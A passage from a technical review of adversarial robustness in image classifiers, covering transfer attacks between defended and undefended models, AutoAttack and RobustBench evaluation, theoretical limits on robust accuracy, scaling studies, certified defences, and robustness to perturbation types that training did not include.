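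The normalised rate helps show whether two models share weaknesses, because it accounts for some targets being hard to fool even directly. But it can make a fairly safe target look vulnerable. The study gives an extreme case among systems that answer questions about images using different versions of CLIP. Examples computed on one defended version fooled another 11.6% of the time, while a direct attack fooled it 12.8% of the time. The normalised rate is therefore 91%, even though the target still answered more than 88% of the questions correctly.

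Sharing an architecture did little to help adversarial examples transfer when only one of the two models was defended. Examples made against the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the defended version 0.4% of the time, and examples made against the defended version fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

The researchers attribute the stronger transfer between defended models to overlap in the input regions where those models are most sensitive. To measure this overlap, they marked each pixel value +1 or −1 by the sign of its gradient, or 0 if the gradient was very small, and calculated the cosine between the resulting maps for two models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) compared unprocessed gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and also found that defended models were more aligned. Aligned sensitivity is therefore a plausible explanation, but neither study tested whether changing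 the alignment changes transfer.

With plain projected gradient descent, the other ordinary models misclassified 2.8% of the ordinary ResNet-50's examples on average. Transfer among defended models was slightly higher in absolute terms. A 2025 attack designed for transfer raised the ordinary models' error to 14.3%, while the error among defended models stayed almost the same, at 5.9%.

### Whether defended targets are still safer

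A larger comparison supports the claims that defended sources work better against defended targets and that those targets remain much safer. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks using 181 models, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They report the share of all images that the target misclassifies, including those it gets wrong without an attack. For defended sources, they used the least robust, the median and the most robust model available. The table shows averages over the attacks, and its last column gives the result for the most effective of those three sources.

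| Targets | Unaltered images | Undefended sources | Best defended source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.7% |

Attacks work best when the source and target models are both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, examples made on a defended source raise the error of defended targets by 6.5 percentage points compared with examples made on an undefended source. Defended targets still make far fewer errors under matched attacks than undefended targets do. The gap is also wide for the strongest single attack on each type of target, which causes 29.5% error on defended CIFAR-10 models and 98.4% on undefended ones.

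Djilani and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the target's prediction. Switching to defended sources lowered the success rate against an undefended ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average, but raised it by about 6 points against defended targets. The strongest attack on a defended Swin-L succeeded 1.26% of the time with undefended sources and 12.55% with defended ones. That attack used the target's outputs to weight the sources.

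These results conflict with those of Awad and colleagues, who found that defended sources also work better against undefended targets. The difference in perturbation budget probably explains much of the conflict. A defended source is hard to fool with a small perturbation, so the attack on it often fails to find a harmful direction. With a large budget, the attack can succeed by changing patterns that many models use. In the *Shared Vulnerabilities* tests, direct attacks on the defended Swin-B succeeded 32.4% of the time with a budget of 4 and 92.4% with a budget of 16. At the larger budget, examples made on Swin-B fooled the ordinary models 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50.

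Awad and colleagues' source models were also only mildly robust, because they were trained on small perturbations. Springer and colleagues had already found that slight robustness makes a source model's adversarial examples transfer better.

A large budget alone does not explain why the defended targets did worse than ordinary ones. The Swin-B examples with a budget of 16 give the opposite result:

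| Target architecture | Ordinary version | Defended version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 68.0% | 19.8% |
| ViT-B | 71.4% | 54.6% |

Here the defended models made about half as many errors. RobustBench ranks ImageNet models on perturbations of up to 4/255, twice the limit used for training in *Defense That Attacks*, so stronger training may explain the difference. The two studies also used different attacks and images.

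Defending one model therefore endangers others only to a limited extent. A public defended model gives attackers a better source to use against other defended models, but this lowers the accuracy of the well-defended models in these tests by only a few percentage points, whereas having no defence lowers it by tens of points. Defending some models also does not protect undefended ones, because attackers can still use undefended sources against them.

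Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether a company should hide that its model is defended. They treated the choice of source and target models as a game and compared an attacker who knows whether the target is defended with one who has to guess. Across nine attacks and two datasets, this knowledge raised the target's expected error by at most 1.04 percentage points, and it made no difference in seven of the 18 combinations.

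More robust source models did not consistently produce adversarial examples that transferred better. Fenaux and colleagues chose ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and found correlations between robustness and transfer success of −0.5 to 0.5 across nine attacks. With only ten models, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The label "defended source" can also be misleading, because an attack can in effect remove the source's defense. One of the attacks, LGV, continues training the source at a high learning rate and computes adversarial examples on snapshots of the model from that training. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 source, it fooled undefended targets 95.5% of the time, far more often than other attacks using that source. Djilani and colleagues tested snapshots that LGV had made from a defended ImageNet model and found that their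 robust accuracy had fallen to zero.

### Architecture, pretraining and training data

The models in each ImageNet or CIFAR-10 comparison learned largely from the same photographs, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the transfer would remain between models trained on separate samples, as in the split-data experiments.

The models also differ in several ways at once. The highest transfer rate between two defended models in *Shared Vulnerabilities* is from Swin-B to ViT-B. Both are transformers from the same research team, so the grid alone cannot show whether the architecture or the training method matters more. Awad and colleagues had a similar problem, because they trained the defended models themselves but downloaded the ordinary ones.

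*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* reduces this problem by building its collection of models systematically. Deepfake detectors classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. The researchers trained a detector for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. Four of the sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contained all four types. This gave 60 detectors and 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

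The researchers perturbed 2,000 manipulated images by up to 8 out of 255, trying to make each detector accept them as real. They counted successes only among images that the target detector had originally recognised as manipulated. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack, CW-EOT, which looks for a perturbation that still works on average when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, resized or made noisy.

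To isolate the effect of architecture, the study held the pretraining and training data of both source and target fixed, then compared pairs that shared an architecture with pairs that did not. It averaged the difference over all combinations and did the same for the other properties. The table shows how much each shared property raised the success rate, in percentage points.

| Property that source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
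|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Sharing any of these properties made transfer more likely, but which mattered most depended on the attack. Architecture mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. The researchers suggest that models with the same architecture respond similarly to small changes to an image, while models with the same data learn similar cues. The two attacks might exploit these similarities to different degrees, but they did not measure gradients or internal features to check.

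Even this design does not fully separate the three properties. In 40 of the 90 combinations behind the architecture figures, part of the apparent effect of architecture may come from shared starting weights, as with the fine-tuned networks in the split-data experiments. The detectors also all used the same real images, and only the manipulated ones differed, so the training-data figures do not show what would happen with completely separate samples.

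None of the detectors was defended, so the results cannot show whether architecture, pretraining and data matter in the same way for adversarially trained models.

### Low transfer from a poorly matched source

If transfer depends on what two models share, a low transfer rate may mean only that the tester chose an unsuitable source model. Two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, fooled a deepfake detector 7.2% and 19.5% of the time, respectively, averaged over all the other detectors as sources. When the researchers instead counted an image as vulnerable if either attack, using any source, produced a version that fooled the target, an average of 96.4% of images were vulnerable.

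A stricter test excluded sources with the target's architecture and sources whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. The figure was still 64.5%. It was 29.7% with AutoAttack alone and 62.6% with CW-EOT alone.

These figures are upper limits on what an attacker could achieve with those sources and attacks. Even in the stricter test, each target faced 60 or 80 attempts per image, from 30 or 40 sources with two attacks each. If each of 60 independent attempts had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time, so the high totals don't mean any single source was reliable. An attacker would also need feedback from the target to know which version had worked.

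*Shared Vulnerabilities* illustrates a poorly matched source more directly, using defences that clean an image before an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it. One of them, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model. Adversarial examples designed to get past a simple filter that averages neighbouring pixels succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those designed to get past a faster generative cleaner, with the same budget and classifier.

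## Benchmarks of how much protection training gives

Benchmarks of adversarial training let the attacker use the target model itself, because the results of transfer tests depend so much on the source model.

### Training against a multi-step attack

Adversarial training took its present form in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to compute the training perturbations. For CIFAR-10, they took seven steps per batch and limited each perturbation to a max norm of 8/255.

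Taking several steps brings the perturbation closer to the true worst case, which also matters for the parameter update. Changing the parameters changes the worst perturbation, so it isn't obvious that training can hold the perturbation fixed while computing the gradient. By Danskin's theorem it can, provided that δ* is the single worst perturbation in the permitted set S:

∇_θ [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)] = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

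A small change in the parameters moves the maximum only slightly, which has almost no effect on the loss. One-step perturbations can be far from the maximum, so one-step training could lower the loss by weakening the attack.

Projected gradient descent doesn't guarantee finding the maximum loss either. But Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different random starts ended with similar losses, so a gradient attack probably couldn't easily find a much higher one. They also found that training against this attack required a large enough network. A small network trained this way on MNIST learned to give every image the same label.

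"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a large MNIST network trained on perturbed samples kept over 89% accuracy under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Training gave only partial protection, and the measured amount depended on the strength of the attack.

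### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack so that a robustness score would depend less on how well a researcher had tuned the attack. It counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four of its attacks:

- projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts automatically;
- a version of the same attack that aims at particular wrong classes and uses a different loss;
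- a search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and needs only the model's outputs, so it still works when the gradient is useless.

The different loss deals with overconfident networks. If a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero. The replacement uses the scores z that the network computes before converting them into probabilities. In its untargeted form, it is:

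−(z_y − z_wrong) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_wrong is the highest score of any other class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes the network more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended models. The *RobustBench* paper reports that almost all defences had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than originally reported. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list classify about 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly but at most 1.35% under attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

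Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the entry rules for the *RobustBench* ranking in the notes to their software. A model's gradients must generally not be zero, its output must not involve randomness, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only mask the gradient.

AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of some models that meet RobustBench's rules. RobustBench therefore accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, and ranks each model by its lowest known robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 entry from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when the evaluation added examples transferred from the adversarially trained model it was built on. The transferred examples exposed errors that the direct attacks had missed, even though the benchmark lets attackers know every parameter.

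### Why published records disagree

Papers from 2026 quote different records for the same benchmark, mainly because of *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. The operation suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average, on the theory that adversarial perturbations depend on these variations more than ordinary classification does. The paper reported record AutoAttack scores on three datasets.

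Suppressing small variations also interferes with the gradient. A tailored attack can keep the suppression when computing the network's output but replace it with a smoother function when computing the gradient. The table compares the original networks with the modified ones.

| Dataset and network | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
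| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

All four apparent gains disappear, and each modified network scores slightly below the original. Papers that quote 75.28% for CIFAR-10 or 62.12% for ImageNet are using the AutoAttack column instead of the lowest known figure.

### The best current scores

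As of April 2026, the leader on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Two published models that RobustBench doesn't list have higher scores. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained for ImageNet on about a billion images from the web.

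| Dataset and max-norm budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leader on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leader on RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

RobustBench lists the network that Mądry and colleagues released at 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the best robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2017. An attacker who knows the parameters of the best CIFAR-10 model can still fool it on a quarter of test images. The ImageNet figures allow perturbations only half as large, so results on the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

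Attacks that rely on transfer are less effective than attacks made directly on the target model. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in a 2026 comparison had an average error of about 47% under AutoAttack. In a similar collection that Fenaux and colleagues tested with the same budget, even examples made on the best defended sources caused an average error of only 21.3%.

### Learning to be robust can take more samples

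One reason for the remaining gap is that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy may be too small for robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The case matches the earlier worked example on linear classifiers, with class means μ and −μ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, except that μ now has length √d.

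Suppose for simplicity that every entry of μ is 1 or −1, and that the learner again estimates μ by averaging n samples. Each weight is off by about σ/√n. On an unaltered input, these errors have random signs and mostly cancel when the classifier adds up the weighted entries, so it can classify well even with a poor estimate of μ.

An attacker who can change each entry by ε prevents the cancellation. The attack lowers the correct score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), and absolute values can't cancel. If the noise in the weights is large, this comes to about 0.8 × ε × d × σ/√n, while the average correct score is only about d. The classifier therefore needs roughly:

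n > 0.64 ε²σ²

One sample is enough for good ordinary accuracy if σ is at most a constant times the fourth root of d. At that limit, σ² grows with √d, and so does the number of samples needed for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning algorithm, not just averaging, needs at least a constant times ε²√d / log d samples for robustness.

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. After one sample, the averaging classifier is right about 98% of the time on unaltered inputs and about 1% of the time under attack. After ten samples, it is right nearly 100% of the time on unaltered inputs and about 93% under attack. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 49 times as many values, so robustness would require seven times as many samples, while one would still be enough for ordinary accuracy.

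The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all either 1 or −1. For these inputs, the classifier can undo a small perturbation by rounding each entry, and a single sample can be enough for robustness too. MNIST, with its nearly black and white pixels, resembles this case more than CIFAR-10 does, which may partly explain why robust accuracy on MNIST was so much higher from the start.

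### Robustness that doesn't carry over to test images

A shortage of samples should produce a gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports such a gap. During adversarial training, robust accuracy kept rising on training images, but on test images it peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates) and then fell. Ordinary training can often continue long after a network fits its training images perfectly without a similar drop in test accuracy.

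The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the peak instead of the final one. A timeline in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) lists a score of 53.42% under AutoAttack for this method. TRADES, a more elaborate method, had reached 53.08%. It trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy. Rice and colleagues trained a larger network, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the apparent progress in training methods up to then could have come from stopping at the right time.

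Rice and colleagues reported about 58% for that network, using a weaker attack. A gain of a few points between two papers from this period may therefore be due more to the attack or to when training stopped than to the method.

Newer methods try to prevent the decline. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports the best and the final network from each run, and finds little difference between them with its method. The method's best AutoAttack scores on three datasets are 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points above those of four earlier methods, so stabilising training closes only a small part of the gap.

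### Patterns that a robust model has to give up

More samples can't help if accuracy and robustness require different answers to the same input. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs such a case. Each input has one strong measurement, which equals the label (1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero when the label is 1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

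A classifier that adds up 784 weak measurements, which average 0.107 for one class and −0.107 for the other, is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.214 can make the weak measurements of either class look exactly like those of the other. A classifier that uses only the strong measurement is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. Consider an input whose strong measurement indicates class 1 while its weak ones indicate class −1. Without an attack, it most likely comes from class −1 and has a misleading strong measurement, which happens to 5% of that class. Under attack, it most likely comes from class 1 and has a correct strong measurement, which is true of 95% of that class. The classifier has to give the same answer in both situations. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if its error on unaltered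 inputs is e, its accuracy under attack is at most:

(0.95 / 0.05) × e = 19e

A classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of inputs under attack. The weak measurements are what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, and their relabelling experiments showed that photographs contain such features too.

It is less clear how much of the gap on real images comes from this conflict. People recognize both the original and the perturbed photographs, so in most cases one answer must be right for both. On CIFAR-10, clean and robust accuracy have also risen together since the 2017 network, clean accuracy from 87.14% to 93.68% and robust accuracy from 44.04% to 73.71%.

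Wu and colleagues varied the weight on the penalty in TRADES from 2 to 6 for a transformer trained with 50 million extra images. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, as the theory would suggest, but robust accuracy barely changed, staying between 70.69% and 71.31%.

### Synthetic images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Since 2021, the leading methods have added millions more from generative models, which learn from existing images to produce new ones of a chosen class. RobustBench lists four versions of one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, that show the progress:

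| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With additional photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training methods also changed between these papers. Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled test that kept the network and the length of training fixed and varied only the share of synthetic images. Without synthetic images, their smaller transformer correctly classified 77.16% of unaltered images and 56.85% under a 40-step attack. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, those figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Using only synthetic images gave almost the same result. The 17-point gain may be larger than for other architectures, because transformers overfit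 small datasets easily.

Synthetic images also seem to reduce the decline in robustness late in training. Wu and colleagues used the final network from each run, without early stopping, and the smaller transformer's AutoAttack score rose from 71.31% to 72.52% when they trained it three times as long.

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used real images, most of them from the web. To reduce the computation needed, they first trained on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. The short second stage apparently makes up for the weak attack in the first. In a test on a smaller network, the final robust accuracy was 52.5% whether the first stage used one step or three.

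The table shows how accuracy rose with the number of different images, the length of training and the size of the network. ViT-H is the larger network. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under a 20-step attack.

| Network | Largest image collection | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 0.29 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
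| ViT-L | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of more varied images, a gain of 1.1 points. The later gains also come from longer training and, in the last row, a larger network.

More data seems to help much less without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models with visible changes such as geometric masks, image corruptions and shifts in style. The attacks' success rate was only 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, and part of that difference may come from model size, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. These attacks had no size limit, so the results can't be compared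 with AutoAttack scores.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, including this one:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss on attacked test images combined with the loss on unaltered ones, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The fit determines the constants A, B and E and the two exponents, and B and E also depend on image quality. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Even with perfect synthetic images, E stays well above zero and corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

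The formula implied that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, and that the number of parameters and the number of training images should grow at about the same rate. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, then beat that record by about one percentage point. The 73.71% network used 300 million different synthetic images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

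Getting close to the ceiling looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time. They propose developing better training algorithms and architectures, which would change the constants in the formula.

The prediction extrapolates from hundreds of training runs to computing budgets roughly a billion times larger than any of them used, and it covers one family of networks on one dataset. A different formula could fit the same runs and level off at a different value, although a second formula the team tried gave a similar limit.

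### Attacked images that also fool people

A limit below 100% makes sense if some attacked images no longer match their labels. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and changing every pixel value by 8/255 can make an indistinct animal look like a different one.

To see how often this happens, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

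These 727 images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person doesn't classify them correctly either. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 images, 72% of the network's errors, are genuine failures.

On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Assuming they would also have recognised every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people, and the 90.46% depends on which network it targeted. The people also misclassified the original versions of some of the 2,629 images. All three belonged to the research team, which acknowledges that the study was small.

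Still, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, because a model that reached it would have to give the original label to images in which most people see something else.

### The cost on unaltered images

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Papers on robustness rarely show by how much, because they compare new defended models with older defended ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 defended models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

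| Dataset and budget | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against the same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first column overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary models also have better architectures and often far more training data. The last column gives the fairest comparison, though the ordinary accuracies come from different papers and software collections with different training methods.

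Training the same network with and without adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this for three sizes of transformer on ImageNet. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. Croce and colleagues list the adversarially trained versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%. The loss is 8 to 9 percentage points, or about a tenth of the original accuracy, which is close to the average of 8.5.

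The averages in *VanillaBench* include models from as early as 2018, and the gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed since. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points, about half the gap for the whole list. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models trail by 13.1 points. Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024.

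The comparison also omits the unlisted models, which do better. Wang and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, which is above the median of 82.6% for the ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison but 7 points below the best. More data and computation can evidently recover much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but the same resources could also go into training an ordinary model.

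### Certified defences

A robust accuracy under AutoAttack can fall when someone finds a better attack, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the answer for a given image. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and return the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives that answer on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below this radius can change it:

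R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the radius is about 0.5. The defender estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a generative model to remove the noise before classification and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

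That figure happens to match the 71.0% for Wang and colleagues' model under AutoAttack, but the perturbation budgets differ. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 4/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius.

Guarantees are much weaker at the perturbation budgets that RobustBench uses. Its CIFAR-10 list includes one certified network, from 2020, with a provable accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so nearly all of its measured robustness is proven. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

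## Tests with attacks that training did not include

Most benchmark scores for defended models come from attacks with the norm and budget that the models trained against, but a real attacker is not limited to those. In a held-out test, the defender trains a model on one size or type of perturbation, and the tester attacks it with another. The tester can then compare the result with that of a model without adversarial training to see how much protection carried over, and with that of a model trained on the held-out attack to see how much was possible.

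Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to such attacks, because its objective includes only the loss for perturbations within the permitted set S. Two networks can therefore do equally well on this objective even if only one withstands a given perturbation outside S. Images far from the training set pose a similar problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* that even a perfect solution might guarantee robustness only around the training images. Whether protection extends further depends on how the network generalises, which researchers have to measure.

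### Larger and smaller perturbations

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of five max-norm budgets. They attacked every network at all five budgets with 20-step projected gradient descent. The table shows accuracy, in bold where the training and attack budgets match.

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
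|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **95.1%** | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | **86.8%** | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | **79.3%** | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | **65.5%** | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | **43.1%** |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one perturbation budget carries over poorly to others, but this is mainly true when the attack is larger than the ones in training. The network trained at 1/255 has 20.5% accuracy against attacks at 8/255. That is less than half the accuracy of the network trained at 8/255, but far higher than that of a network with no adversarial training.

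The network trained at 8/255 loses little robustness to smaller perturbations. It comes within 3.5 percentage points of the best result at 2/255 and matches the best at 4/255. This makes sense, because the perturbations allowed at 8/255 include all the smaller ones. Perturbation sizes between those in the table cause no special difficulty either. The main drawback of training for large perturbations is an 11-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images.

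The pattern also appears in text. Hou and Liu trained news article classifiers against an attack that replaces words with similar ones, and varied how different the replacements could be. When the attack used the loosest limit, classifiers trained with a tight limit were 7.0% accurate, while those trained with the loosest limit were 23.3% accurate. Their accuracy on unaltered articles differed by only one percentage point.

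A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget can pick one at random for each training step. On CIFAR-10, this gave 87.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 39.2% at 8/255, a compromise between the networks in the table. Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features. When they gave it the correct budget, it reached 93.9% on unaltered images and 45.2% at 8/255.

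A defender doesn't know the attacker's budget in advance, however. When the network was always given a budget of 8/255 as input, its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 87.4%. Its average accuracy over the five budgets was 73.1%, compared with 71.2% for ordinary training at random budgets. The method also did badly in one test on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Even when given the correct budget, a larger network kept only 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only for that budget.

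### Other norms, rotations and shifts

Changing the type of perturbation can remove almost all of the protection. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compared max-norm and Euclidean-norm perturbations with two other types. One limits the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. The other rotates an image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels.

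An MNIST network trained on max-norm attacks classified about 91% of digits correctly under max-norm attack. Its accuracy was 11.3% under Euclidean attack, hardly better than the 8.5% of an ordinary network, and 0.2% when the attacker rotated and shifted the digits. A network trained on rotations and shifts withstood 94.6% of those attacks but no max-norm attacks.

Training against one type of perturbation can partly protect against another. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against L1 perturbations had 53.4% accuracy under max-norm attack, compared with 71.0% for a network trained against the max norm and 0.0% for an ordinary network. The network trained only against the max norm had just 16.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose either the L1 or the max norm.

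To explain the conflict, Tramèr and Boneh return to the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which each input has one strong measurement, equal to 1 or −1, and many weak ones. With the earlier numbers (784 weak measurements that average 0.107 or −0.107, depending on the class), the two attackers have opposite strengths:

- A max-norm attacker with a budget of 0.214 can make all the weak measurements look like those of the other class, but can barely move the strong one.
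- An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong measurement, but can change the sum of the weak ones, which averages 84, by only 2.

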